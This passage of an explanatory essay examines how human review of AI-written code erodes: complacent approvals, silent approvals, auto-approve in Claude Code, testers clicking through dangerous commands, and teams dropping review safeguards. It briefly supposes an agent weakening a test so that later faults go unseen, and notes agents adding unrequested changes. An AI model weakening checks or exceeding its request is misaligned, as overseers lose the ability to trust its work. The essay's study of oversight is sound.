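Real inspections are more complicated than this example. If inspection finds only half the defects, the break-even point doubles to 25%, which makes skipping more reasonable. If the possible loss is a security breach that takes 50 hours to clean up, inspection is worthwhile whenever the probability exceeds 0.5%. The reviewer spends the 15 minutes himself, while a missed defect may take two hours of somebody else's time, so skipping inspection may make sense for him but be bad for the team. He also can't notice that the defect rate has risen again if he never looks. Even a well-calibrated reviewer therefore has a reason to inspect some changes closely, including ones he expects to be fine.

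A plain comment review normally contains comments, but many approvals contain none, so the number of comments per review falls automatically when approvals replace comment reviews. This probably explains some of the −0.556 correlation between approvals and comments. Human comments could also have fallen because AI reviewers had already raised the same points. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* notes that automated agents account for a substantial portion of the review activity on AI-generated pull requests.

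The evidence on workload is also weak. Longer delays are consistent with a growing backlog, but the correlation between delay and approval was only 0.08 and could easily be due to chance. A survey of developers who use coding agents, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), gives some support. Developers who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding agreed more strongly that they approved code they did not fully understand. These are correlated questionnaire answers, so poor understanding of the code might instead have made supervision feel demanding. Still, they suggest that some of these approvals did not reflect well-calibrated trust, since the developers said they hadn't fully understood the code.

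### Complacency experiments

Psychologists could study complacency more directly because they controlled when the automation failed. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people operated a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored other systems for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

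Parasuraman and colleagues tested how well people caught malfunctions that an automated detection routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the missed malfunctions than those whose routine varied. The researchers concluded that the constant reliability had made them complacent.

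When monitoring was the participants' only task, they caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. So workload and complacency may together explain what happened on GitHub, with complacency appearing as workload grows. A reviewer might keep checking an agent that is usually right when he has nothing else to do, but stop when he has a backlog and his own code to write.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review of this research, concludes that complacency affects novices and experts alike, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. The review also finds that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions don't prevent it. If code review works the same way, reminding senior developers to be careful would achieve little.

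These experiments have the failure data that Yu and colleagues lacked, but missed failures don't prove that people monitored too little. Watching the gauges takes attention away from steering, so even the best strategy will miss some failures. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated how often a person should check the automated task in a simulation of this kind and applied the model to earlier results. People using automation whose reliability was high and constant monitored it inefficiently, but they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. The model's developers therefore doubt that complacency explains the poor monitoring.

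Code review also happens much more slowly. The participants had to notice a malfunction while it was on the screen, but a reviewer can leave a pull request open overnight and return to it. The 20 minutes in the simulator therefore can't be used to predict how soon a reviewer's attention would fade, or whether it would recover after a weekend.

### The follow-up on comment language

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up three months after the first paper, tested whether reviewers' comments had become vaguer, as they might have if reviewers had stopped thinking about the code. It used the same 400 reviewers and 11,429 reviews, so it can't independently confirm the rise in approvals, but it adds an analysis of 10,104 inline comments.

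The researchers measured how varied each comment's vocabulary was, how unpredictable its words were, how often it mentioned specific pieces of code, and whether it contained a question or a proposed action. None of the four measures declined as reviewers gained experience. For individual reviewers, each measure fell about as often as it rose. Excluding very short comments, which are hard to score, did not change the result.

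The comments didn't get shorter either, averaging 17.6 words in the first decile and 17.5 in the last. Words per review fell almost entirely because reviewers wrote fewer comments. The comments they did write were as specific as before. This is some evidence that they weren't reviewing without paying attention, but it doesn't show what they did in the reviews where they wrote nothing. A reviewer who inspects every third change closely and ignores the rest would still write good comments on the changes he inspects.

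The follow-up also tested whether approval or language changed first. It used a Granger test, which checks whether past values of one measure improve predictions of another beyond what the other's own past values provide. Changes in approval helped predict later changes in how often comments mentioned specific code. The reverse relationship was weak and disappeared after a correction for the number of tests. Monitoring comments may therefore not catch habituation early, since approval had already changed by the time the comments did.

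That result holds for only one of the four language measures, and that measure had no overall trend. The test also divided reviewers' experience into 50 steps, but half the reviewers had submitted about 17 reviews or fewer. Most people contributed nothing to most steps, so the apparent order of events may depend largely on the busiest reviewers.

A different method did find a change in the comments. The researchers used a language model to turn each comment into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for comments with similar meanings. For each reviewer, they measured the distance between the average early comment and the average late comment. The distance was 0.444, compared with 0.330 when they shuffled the reviewer's comments into random order. Reviewers' comments had changed, but in a different direction for each person.

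Reviewers' comments can change without getting worse. A reviewer who moves from the code for an online shop's discounts to the code for its login page will write about passwords instead of prices, and the embeddings of his comments will shift even if he reads just as carefully. The researchers found that the mix of topics changed with experience.

Yu and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict whether five consecutive comments came from the early or late half of a reviewer's history. It reached an F1 score of 0.74, which combines the share of "late" predictions that were correct with the share of late examples the classifier identified. Because 55% of the examples were late, a program that always answers "late" would score 0.71. The classifier distinguished the two halves a little, but it labelled roughly six in ten early examples as late. They suggest that embeddings could be used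 to monitor habituation, but the classifier was trained to recognise late comments, and nobody had established that reviewers were habituated by that stage.

The follow-up also weakens one of the earlier controls. The first paper reports that approval of human-written pull requests fell over the period, while the follow-up reports no clear change. Approval of agent-written pull requests still rose relative to approval of human-written ones, but the reported fall in the human rate is weak evidence. Both papers report having no data on how many defects appeared after the code was merged.

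### Approving and interrupting in Claude Code

People can also supervise an agent while it writes code. At the time of Anthropic's first study, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, required users by default to approve each action, such as editing a file or running a command. Users could instead turn on full auto-approve and interrupt the agent when they disagreed with what it was doing.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift in strategy from approving individual steps to watching the work as a whole.

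If the same thing happens in code review, a rise in approvals need not mean less oversight. Reviewers might approve small changes quickly and save their attention for the design. But interruptions may have risen for other reasons. Users who must approve every action can stop the agent by declining one, so they have little need to interrupt. Once they turn approvals off, interrupting is the only way to stop the agent. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each step.

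Interrupting isn't always oversight either. The most common reason, at 32%, was to give the agent missing technical context or a correction, but 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same data that experienced users don't intervene much more often. They interrupt 9% of turns, nearly double the 5% for less experienced users, but still leave more than nine turns in ten uninterrupted.

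Users seem to make most corrections after the agent has finished. *SWE-chat* (2026), which analysed separate records of Claude Code sessions, found that users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns but pushed back after about 46% of prompts. This was true even in sessions where the agent wrote all the code. Anthropic's interruption rate therefore leaves out most of users' objections.

Anthropic also grouped users by how many sessions they had completed, whereas Yu and colleagues compared each reviewer with themselves. The people in Anthropic's charts had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had used the tool very heavily for a few months. These users may have been more willing than others to use auto-approve from the start.

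Among Anthropic employees, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled. This is what we would expect if the employees' trust in Claude Code was justified. But Claude judged whether the tasks had succeeded, and the employees were supervising their own company's product.

Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a less favourable picture of step-by-step approval. It reports that users approve 97% of the prompts that ask permission for a single action but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. The same users evidently pay attention to some decisions and click through others. That could be a sensible division of effort, since most individual commands are harmless and a bad plan wastes a lot of work.

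Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study to see how people respond to dangerous commands. Partway through each session, the researchers changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Safer commands can't explain this drop because the command shown was always dangerous, whereas cleaner code might explain the decline in GitHub comments.

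The test asked people to judge single commands, which takes seconds, so it doesn't measure code review. The testers also had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic doesn't report whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, people who click through quickly may have made up a larger share of the group that had already seen 50 prompts. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands and now replaces most of the prompts.

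### Rotation and audits of long approval runs

Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too large a share of the agents' pull requests. They also propose having a second person inspect the code after a long run of approvals by one reviewer, and showing reviewers their own approval trend next to data on later defects. They didn't test any of these measures, so it isn't known whether any would help reviewers find more defects.

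Rotating reviewers would help if experience with agents makes people careless, but it would also send code changes to people who know the code less well. A replacement might not know how the shop's invoices work and so would miss the invoice bug. Rotation also does little on a team where agents write most of the code, since everyone soon becomes an experienced reviewer of agents. And if attention fades within one sitting, as it did in the flight simulator, rotating reviewers every month would be too slow.

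A long run of approvals doesn't by itself show that a reviewer has stopped reading, because good code can produce one too. Suppose 5% of an agent's changes have defects, and a perfect reviewer rejects those and approves the rest. The chance that the next 20 decisions are all approvals is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If 20% of the changes had defects, the chance would be about 1%. Finding out whether a run came from good code or from a reviewer who wasn't reading requires inspecting the code again.

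That second inspection may be the most useful part of the proposal, because it would estimate the defect rate. A colleague who re-read those 20 approved changes and found four serious defects would have good reason to think the reviewer had trusted the agent too much. Finding none would be reassuring, though 20 changes are too few to rule out a problem. At 15 minutes each, the check would take five hours. A team that wanted the defect rate for all its reviewers would do better to sample approved changes at random, or to seed a few defects, than to wait for long runs. Reviewers who knew about the audit could also avoid a long run by leaving a trivial comment now and then, so the comment counts would overstate how carefully they were reviewing.

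## How teams divide review between people and AI tools

How closely people read a change depends on their team as well as their own habits. The team decides which pull requests need a person, which ones an AI reviewer can handle alone, and how many each person must review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 28 months at one company, during which these decisions changed.

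The company has several hundred engineers and sells a platform that businesses use to support their customers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, and AI reviewers had checked most of them. People were reviewing AI-authored code and working beside AI reviewers at the same time, so the study can't separate the effects of the two.

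### Which human reviews disappeared

By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Since 68% and 84% add up to 152%, at least 52% of pull requests had both a human and an AI review, and between 16% and 32% had only an AI review.

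Substantive reviews, those with a comment written by a person, fell from about 39% of pull requests to 21%. Silent approvals held steady at about 50%, according to He and colleagues, though subtracting the substantive share from total human coverage gives 50% before and 47% after. Substantive reviews therefore account for about 18 of the 21 percentage points of lost human coverage, and silent approvals for the other 3.

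The total number of pull requests also grew, which the shares don't reflect. The table shows what happened for every 100 pull requests the company used to produce, assuming the earlier shares and the earlier volume cover the same months.

| | Share before | Share after | Number before | Number after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive human review | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval only | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
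| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100% | 100% | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, even though the share they commented on nearly halved. If ten people did the reviewing at first and fifteen did it later, each would have commented on an average of 3.9 pull requests before and 4.3 after, but approved 5.0 without commenting before and 9.7 after. Similarly, the company's records show that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number each reviewer approved without commenting roughly doubled.

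So reviewers apparently had a fairly fixed amount of time for reviews that needed a comment, and the additional changes got a silent approval or no human review. In this example, a reviewer's share of silent approvals would rise from 56% to 69%, even though they commented on as many changes a month as before. Someone looking only at that reviewer's history could mistake the rise for the individual drift towards approval described earlier.

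AI-authored pull requests didn't get less human attention than others. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was announced, AI-authored ones were about as likely to get a human review and received about 9% more human comments. They also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge, but didn't go through more rounds of revision. The researchers think reviewers were more engaged, though the AI-authored changes may have been harder in ways that adjusting for size doesn't capture.

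The company kept up with the surge by putting fewer changes through careful review, which was still slower than before. Before the surge, 90% of pull requests with a substantive review were finished within about 63 hours. That time peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. For all pull requests, the equivalent time peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. Late in the period, the company also began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review. The official target counted merged pull requests, so it measured the extra output but not how review had changed.

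### What flat revert rates can miss

He et al. found no sign of an increase in the share of changes the company had to undo or repair, which should have risen if less human review let more defects through. Reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. The number of reverts per developer grew 1.4 times, while the number of pull requests per developer grew 1.8 times.

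They also checked whether authors had to fix their own AI-authored changes. Authors were about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within seven days of merging an AI-authored change than after merging other code. But they were also about five points more likely to open a new feature there, which suggests that they were busier rather than that the changes were worse. The net difference was 0.3 points after seven days and 0.6 after fourteen, and either could easily be due to chance.

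This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which is all that He and colleagues claim, but smaller problems could remain. The seven-day result has a p-value of 0.78, which implies a standard error of roughly one percentage point, so the data are still compatible with about two extra fixes per 100 pull requests. That could mean a lot of defects at a company that merges thousands of changes a month.

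The follow-up test also does not measure whether the company's lighter reviewing let more defects into its code. It compares AI-authored changes with other changes from the same month, and both were about equally likely to get a human review. If lighter reviewing made both groups worse by a similar amount, the difference between them would stay near zero. The company-wide revert rate does allow a comparison over time, but developers often fix a fault without reverting the change that caused it.

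Both measures could easily miss the discount change from the earlier sections. Suppose nobody notices the failing invoices until the end of the month, and a developer on the invoice team then fixes the problem in another repository. There is no revert, and the fix doesn't count because it comes too late and from the wrong developer.

Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, much faster than pull requests overall. Developers may have been clearing old defects with the help of AI, or repairing new ones. He and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they had no access to the issue tracker. Part of the increase may also come from AI tools writing more uniform titles, since the researchers sorted pull requests mainly by title.

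### Longer waits at other companies

A company can also keep its people reviewing and let changes wait. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University found longer waits after companies adopted coding agents, using data from more than 700 software companies from 2021 to March 2026. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, they used records of AI use and GitHub activity to date each company's adoption. They then compared companies before and after adoption, making use of the differences in when companies adopted.

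After adoption, companies produced 23% more pull requests, and TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average time in review rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, or 49%. A standard result about queues shows what this means for a team:

open pull requests = pull requests opened per day × average days each stays open

With 1.23 times as many items arriving for review and each staying open 1.49 times as long, a typical company would have about 1.83 times as many open at any moment. Its reviewers would see the backlog nearly double, although the company's output had grown by less than a quarter.

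The share of pull requests where reviewers required changes also nearly doubled, and comments per pull request rose by 35%, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. The share of employees who reviewed code rose by 14%. These companies seem to have met the extra volume with more human effort, whereas the company in He and colleagues' study relied mainly on AI reviewers.

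The rise in comments may exaggerate this effort. By March 2026, 80% of the companies used some AI for review, and AI agents wrote 23.3% of all review comments. If the 35% increase includes those comments, and AI wrote almost none before, then people wrote only about 4% more comments per pull request than before (1.35 × 0.767 ≈ 1.04), and nearly all the growth would have come from AI reviewers. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover different periods, but the 35% increase can't be taken as evidence of closer human scrutiny without knowing who wrote the comments.

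Chen and Stratton found no significant increase in the number of completed tasks and features. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, likewise conclude that human bottlenecks weaken AI's productivity gains before software reaches users. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that AI effort is a poor replacement for human effort and adding more of it helps little unless human effort also increases. Their estimate covers the whole process from writing code to releasing it, and review is only one stage where work could pile up.

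The finding on waiting times may apply only to coding agents. Jellyfish, the analytics company that supplied Chen and Stratton's data, announced an earlier version of their research that covered 500 companies. In the announcement, Jellyfish said its own data showed pull requests moving faster. The results could differ because the later analysis separates agents from assistants that only help a person complete code.

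### Faster decisions in open-source projects

In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source GitHub projects. Each project started with no AI reviewer, then gained a simple one and later an agent.

The researchers grouped the projects by how quickly AI reviewers spread. In the table, "before" means before any AI reviewer, and "after" means the agent era.

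| Adoption pattern | Share of projects | Pull requests with AI review, second and third eras | Days per 1,000 lines, before and after | "Review Buddies", before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 46% | 8%, then 36% | 8.5 to 6.0 | 47.8% to 63.4% |
| Rapid, from the first tools | 22% | 91%, then 93% | 5.4 to 5.3 | 45.9% to 69.1% |
| Rapid, once agents arrived | 32% | 19%, then 76% | 10.4 to 5.9 | 36.4% to 48.8% |

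Zhong and colleagues conclude that projects that adopted AI tools gradually or waited for agents reached decisions faster, but their review quality did not improve. Projects that adopted the first tools heavily got no faster, and more of their pull requests showed "review smells", which are warning signs in the review process. Both conclusions depend heavily on how the researchers measured speed and quality.

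The speed measure was the number of days from opening to decision, divided by the size of the change in thousands of lines. A 20-line change that takes one day scores 50 days per thousand lines. If the author adds another 20 lines and the decision still takes one day, the score falls to 25 and the review looks twice as fast.

Code changes may well have become larger over these years. At He and colleagues' company, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which alone would lower the score by 43% if review times stayed the same. The score fell by 43% in the projects that adopted agents rapidly and by 29% in those that adopted them gradually, so growth like that could account for the entire improvement. Zhong and colleagues report that the share of changes over 500 lines stayed flat, but a typical change could still have grown from 35 lines to 61.

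A simpler measure in the same study suggests that some of the speed-up was real. Zhong and colleagues flagged any pull request that took more than two days to decide, whatever its size. In the two groups that appeared to get faster, reviews that an agent started or that several agents joined were less likely to be flagged than reviews by people alone, even after adjusting for the size of the change. The improvement in days per thousand lines is still a poor guide to how much time anyone saved, and the study has no comparison group because all 207 projects adopted AI reviewers.

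The quality result has a more basic problem. Most of the difference in review smells came from one called Review Buddies, which applies when the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. It is meant to catch authors who get a narrow range of opinions because they always turn to the same colleague. Zhong and colleagues counted AI tools as reviewers, so a tool that comments on every pull request triggers the smell for every author. An author whose code is reviewed by five colleagues in turn would be flagged once the team installed such a tool, even if all five kept reviewing.

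The smell appeared in 16% of reviews by people alone, 60% of reviews involving the earlier AI tools and 53% of reviews involving agents. An AI reviewer could narrow a team's perspective if people stopped adding their own views, but measuring that would require applying the rule only to human reviewers.

Another smell, Lack of Review, has the opposite problem. It applies when nobody except the author takes part, and an AI reviewer also counts as taking part here. A project that replaced all its human reviewers with one tool would score worse on Review Buddies and no worse on Lack of Review. Neither smell shows how many pull requests no person looked at, and neither measures defects in the merged code.

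The division of work between people and AI tools varied with who commented first. When one of the earlier AI tools joined a discussion that people had started, the people wrote a median of four comments, compared with two when no AI took part. When agents started the review or several took part, they handled the inspection in 75% to 95% of cases. The agents posted a summary of the change, and a person replied with a single short comment. One such reply was "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me." The project then merged the change.

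In these reviews, AI inspects the change and a person makes the decision. One reviewer had apparently at least tried to reproduce a bug. Others may have read the whole change or only the summary, and they would leave the same short comment in either case.

The kind of work that AI reviewed also changed in the gradual projects. The first tools were twice as likely to take part in routine maintenance as in other pull requests. Agents were 1.4 times as likely to take part in new features as in other work, and 1.3 times as likely to take part in restructuring existing code. Teams first used AI for routine maintenance and later involved it in changes that require more knowledge of the project.

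### Who reviews an agent's pull request

When a coding agent writes the change, it can be unclear who counts as an independent reviewer. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, examined the pull request histories of 2,860 GitHub repositories with work by both agents and people. They calculated the following shares for each project, then averaged them across projects.

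| People taking part in the review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

For an agent's pull request, "the author" means the developer who started the agent. If the agent is considered a tool, that developer is checking her own work, and only the last two rows count as independent review. They add up to 25.4% for agents' work and 48.0% for people's. If the agent is considered the author, the developer's review also counts as independent, and the total for agents' work rises to 65.5%. Agents' code therefore gets either about half as much independent review as people's code or considerably more, depending on who counts as the author.

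Both readings are reasonable, and which is better depends on the kind of mistake. A developer who asked an agent for the discount change can spot a wrong condition in code she didn't write. But she also chose to return null for expired codes, so she is less likely to notice that this was a bad idea. A colleague who knows the invoices might notice, but by this measure agents' pull requests reach such a colleague much less often.

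More encouragingly, the share of agents' pull requests that projects merged with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 12% by February 2026, close to the steady 14% for people's pull requests. (The 34.5% in the table is higher because it includes the early months and gives small projects the same weight as large ones.) Agarwal and colleagues contrast this fall with the rising approval rates that Yu and colleagues found, but both can be true because Yu and colleagues counted only reviews that people submitted. A team could begin reviewing more of its agents' work while each reviewer approved more readily.

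This trend is also the opposite of the one at He and colleagues' company, where human review coverage fell. People there reviewed nearly everything at first, and then the amount to review tripled. The open-source projects at first merged much of their agents' work unchecked, perhaps as an experiment, and later treated it more like other contributors' work. The open-source figures are averages over a changing set of projects, so some of the improvement may come from more cautious projects adopting agents later.

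Teams also seem to choose which agent work to review by how risky it looks. In projects that merged some changes without review, no person looked at 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their restructuring and 25% of their bug fixes. The unreviewed share of people's pull requests varied only from 8% to 14% across types of work. Skipping review of tests may be a poor way to save effort, because if an agent weakens a test, reviewers of later changes may not see it fail when those changes contain faults.

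The lack of a second reviewer may also help explain why findings about waiting times conflict. Agarwal and colleagues found that by early 2026 projects merged agents' pull requests in a median of two to three hours, compared with about eight for people's. But LinearB, a company that measures software productivity, found that agents' pull requests waited more than five times as long for review as others. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa* reports that LinearB's figures come from 253 organisations. A developer who can merge her own agent's work has little reason to wait, but in a company that requires a colleague's approval, someone else has to be willing to review it. LinearB's own explanation is that an agent's change often has no clear owner.

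### Rules for merging without a person

Formal policies differ as much as these practices do. StrongDM bans human review, while Debian and OWASP require it. The company that He and colleagues describe ended up in between, with automatic approval for some changes and human review for others.

Review takes up scarce time even at AI laboratories. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* reports a June 2026 talk by Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Anthropic's Claude Code. She said that writing code and tests rarely slows her team down any more, but that verification, code review and security now do. Zhong and colleagues cite posts from Google and Amazon warning that faster code generation can overwhelm human reviewers.

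The earlier example shows why a company in this position can't just insist that people review everything. Ten reviewers handled 89 pull requests, or 8.9 each. At that pace, reviewing all 310 would take about 35 people. The fifteen available could cover 43% of them, so the team has to hire, work faster, let changes wait or choose which ones to leave out of human review.

A team can also limit how many pull requests reach its reviewers. *the final bottleneck*, an essay about faster code production, gives the example of Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't yet trust. This protects the reviewers' time, but a company can't turn away its own engineers as easily as an open-source project can turn away strangers.

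Many developers favour sorting changes by risk. Besides their GitHub analysis, Agarwal and colleagues collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads, used a language model to label a sample of 3,100, and used the claims they found to build a theory of how AI affects review. They propose that requiring a person's approval for every change makes changes wait longer, while requiring it only for important ones lets routine work through quickly. One source in their sample wanted a lead engineer to review anything that touches security, authentication or core data structures. The claims are practitioners' opinions, some from vendors, and the researchers present the theory as something to test.

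Sorting by risk works only if the team can recognise a risky change before anyone has read it closely. A rule that sends every edit of the invoice module to a person wouldn't catch the discount change, which breaks that module without editing it. An agent that explored the project might find the connection and raise the risk level, but then the team would be relying on the AI reviewer to decide when a person should step in. Inspecting a random sample of the "routine" changes would show how often the sorting goes wrong.

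One weakness of requiring human approval is that a silent approval satisfies the rule. At He and colleagues' company, half of all pull requests had only a silent approval even before the surge. A stricter rule there might have produced more silent approvals instead of more reading. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside output, decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and track the code that people no longer look at.

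Atomic Object's *Here's What Happened When I Revisited Our Code Review Experiment* is a developer's account of a client team that made human review optional, so that an AI tool's approval was enough to merge. The team agreed on some norms in advance, but they didn't last. Developers were supposed to share their pull requests with others and ask a person to review the riskier ones. The team also planned to invest in automated tests.

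Within a few weeks, the team had abandoned most of this. Developers stopped sharing pull requests and requesting reviewers, even for changes they had agreed were risky, and the tests never became a priority. The author blames pressure to deliver. Nobody had decided to drop the safeguards, but each one took time and the tool let people merge without it. If the team had set its platform to block risky changes until a person approved them, developers couldn't have forgotten to ask for a review, though busy ones could still have approved changes without reading them.

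The AI reviewers did reasonably well. They caught bugs and, when the descriptions were good, could check whether a change met the business requirements. But the author missed having colleagues point out a better design or a problem that someone had already solved elsewhere. Developers on this mostly remote team also lost track of what the others were working on. Regular meetings helped a little at first, but eventually people knew so little about each other's work that they ran out of things to discuss.

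This is one person's recollection and includes no defect counts. The author doesn't conclude that optional review is always a mistake. They later found the same policy more manageable on a smaller team that shared an office, where people already knew what their colleagues were doing.

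## What human reviewers look for and talk about now

Project records can show that a reviewer comments less than before, but not what he was looking for or whether he still uses reviews to teach colleagues. Newman and colleagues asked reviewers directly, interviewing 24 developers at a large multinational company, most chosen for their heavy review loads, and then surveying 2,590 developers there in July and August 2026.

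The survey's questions about change went only to people who had worked professionally before AI began writing code. The table shows how 322 of them responded.

| Compared with before AI-assisted authoring | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| My reviews have shifted towards design and intent | 71% | 14% |
| Reviews feel less like opportunities for mentoring | 62% | 19% |
| I spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem | 56% | 15% |
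| Review drains me more | 56% | 24% |
| I have less patience and focus for review | 53% | 19% |
| Review is less valuable for learning new coding approaches | 50% | 28% |
| Authors discuss design with me less in advance | 44% | 20% |
| Review is less valuable for maintaining my understanding of the codebase | 43% | 38% |
| Authors take my comments less personally | 31% | 12% |

These are recollections, and only 9% of the people invited took part. The researchers also invited only developers who had posted a comment in the previous six weeks, so they would have missed anyone who had gradually started approving everything without comment.

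### More attention to design and intent

Interviewees gave two reasons for the shift towards design. Some said AI now removes small errors before they start reviewing, and one hoped this would allow "much richer higher-level review". Others said they have too much to read. In the survey, 60% said they now see oversized pull requests more often, and 47% said they more often review less thoroughly than they want to. These reviewers may concentrate on design because they have no time for the rest.

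Reviewers' comments can shift towards design without reviewers thinking more about it. Suppose a reviewer used to write ten comments on a typical change, three about design and seven about details. An AI reviewer now makes six of the comments about details first, so the human writes only four. The share about design rises from 30% to 75%, but the number is still three. The 56% who spend more effort checking that a change solves the right problem are better evidence that reviewers are doing something extra.

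Some of this effort probably makes up for conversations that no longer happen. Interviewees said an agent can build a prototype so quickly that authors skip the design discussion. With the discount change, the team might once have discussed, before anyone edited a file, whether an expired code should return null. Now the reviewer first sees that decision in a finished pull request. Agents also add things nobody requested. One interviewee often asks authors whether they meant to include something, and they often say no.

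Survey respondents said that descriptions lacking context had become less common, but interviewees complained that AI-written descriptions leave out why the author made the change. Both may be right, since an agent can reliably describe its edits without access to the reason for the request.

Reviewers can safely leave the details to AI only if it catches the problems in them. Of those asked, 54% said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but broke how people view their mail 99% of the time. The team noticed only after merging it. A reviewer who checked only the purpose of the change would have missed the fault.

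### The same engineers six months apart

Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, also relied on people's own comparisons between working with AI and without it, but they asked the same people twice. They surveyed software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 eligible engineers answered both times. Participants rated whether using an AI assistant made them spend less or more time on six tasks, from 1 (much less) to 5 (much more). For the 88 with complete answers, the researchers calculated:

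balance = average of reviewing, testing and debugging − average of designing, writing and refactoring

The average balance rose from 0.26 to 0.53, a shift towards checking that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). The rating for reviewing alone rose from 2.93 to 3.16, but that change was not statistically significant.

The three checking tasks still averaged only 2.92 at the second survey, just below the neutral 3, so these engineers didn't report that AI had given them more checking to do overall. They reported that it saved much more time on creating code than on checking it, which would make checking a larger share of their remaining work.

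The questionnaire also did not define "reviewing", so some people probably counted reading their own assistant's output. Vella and Blincoe propose the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing, evaluating and correcting AI, much of which happens before a colleague has a pull request to review. Between the surveys, 82% of the matched participants changed their combination of tools, so the shift may reflect different tools as much as growing experience.

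### Judging risk when the author may not have read the code

Reviewers have long decided how closely to read a change based on the author's record, seniority and knowledge of the code. This works because people are fairly consistent. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) points out that colleagues can learn a human author's strengths and weaknesses, while a language model's are uneven and unpredictable. It also argues that reviewers now spread their effort without regard to risk.

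Reviewers can rely much less on an author's record when she may not have read the code she submits. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees used to go easier on people who usually write working code, but now gives every pull request "the exact same scrutiny as if an intern has written the code". In the survey, 49% said they more often met authors who couldn't explain or justify a change, while 26% said this happened less often.

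In the earlier inspection example, an inspection took 15 minutes and a missed defect lost the team 120, so inspecting was worthwhile when more than 12.5% of changes had defects. Suppose a senior developer reads half of what her agent writes. Of the changes she reads, 4% still have defects, compared with 20% of those she doesn't. Her overall rate is 12%, so a reviewer who knows only that rate, and can't tell which changes she read, would skip them all. For each unread change he skips, he saves 15 minutes but the team loses an average of 24.

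Some reviewers respond by trusting all heavy AI users less. An engineer in Vella and Blincoe's study trusts them "much less to know what exactly their code is doing". This distrust is understandable, but it doesn't distinguish developers who read every line their agents write from those who read none.

Labels on AI-written code could help reviewers decide what to check. One interviewee in Newman and colleagues' study checks every condition in code he knows a person wrote, while another, on learning that AI wrote the whole change, also asks whether it is right at all. Others found it hard to say how much of a pull request AI had written, or didn't find such disclosures useful. In the example above, the reviewer needs to know which changes the senior developer has read, but a "written with AI" label would apply to all her changes.

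### Mentoring and the tone of comments

When a reviewer explains why returning null will break the invoices, the author may paste his comment into her agent. The agent fixes the problem, but she may not learn how invoices work. One interviewee who used to mentor engineers through review now feels like "just a pass through back to these LLMs".

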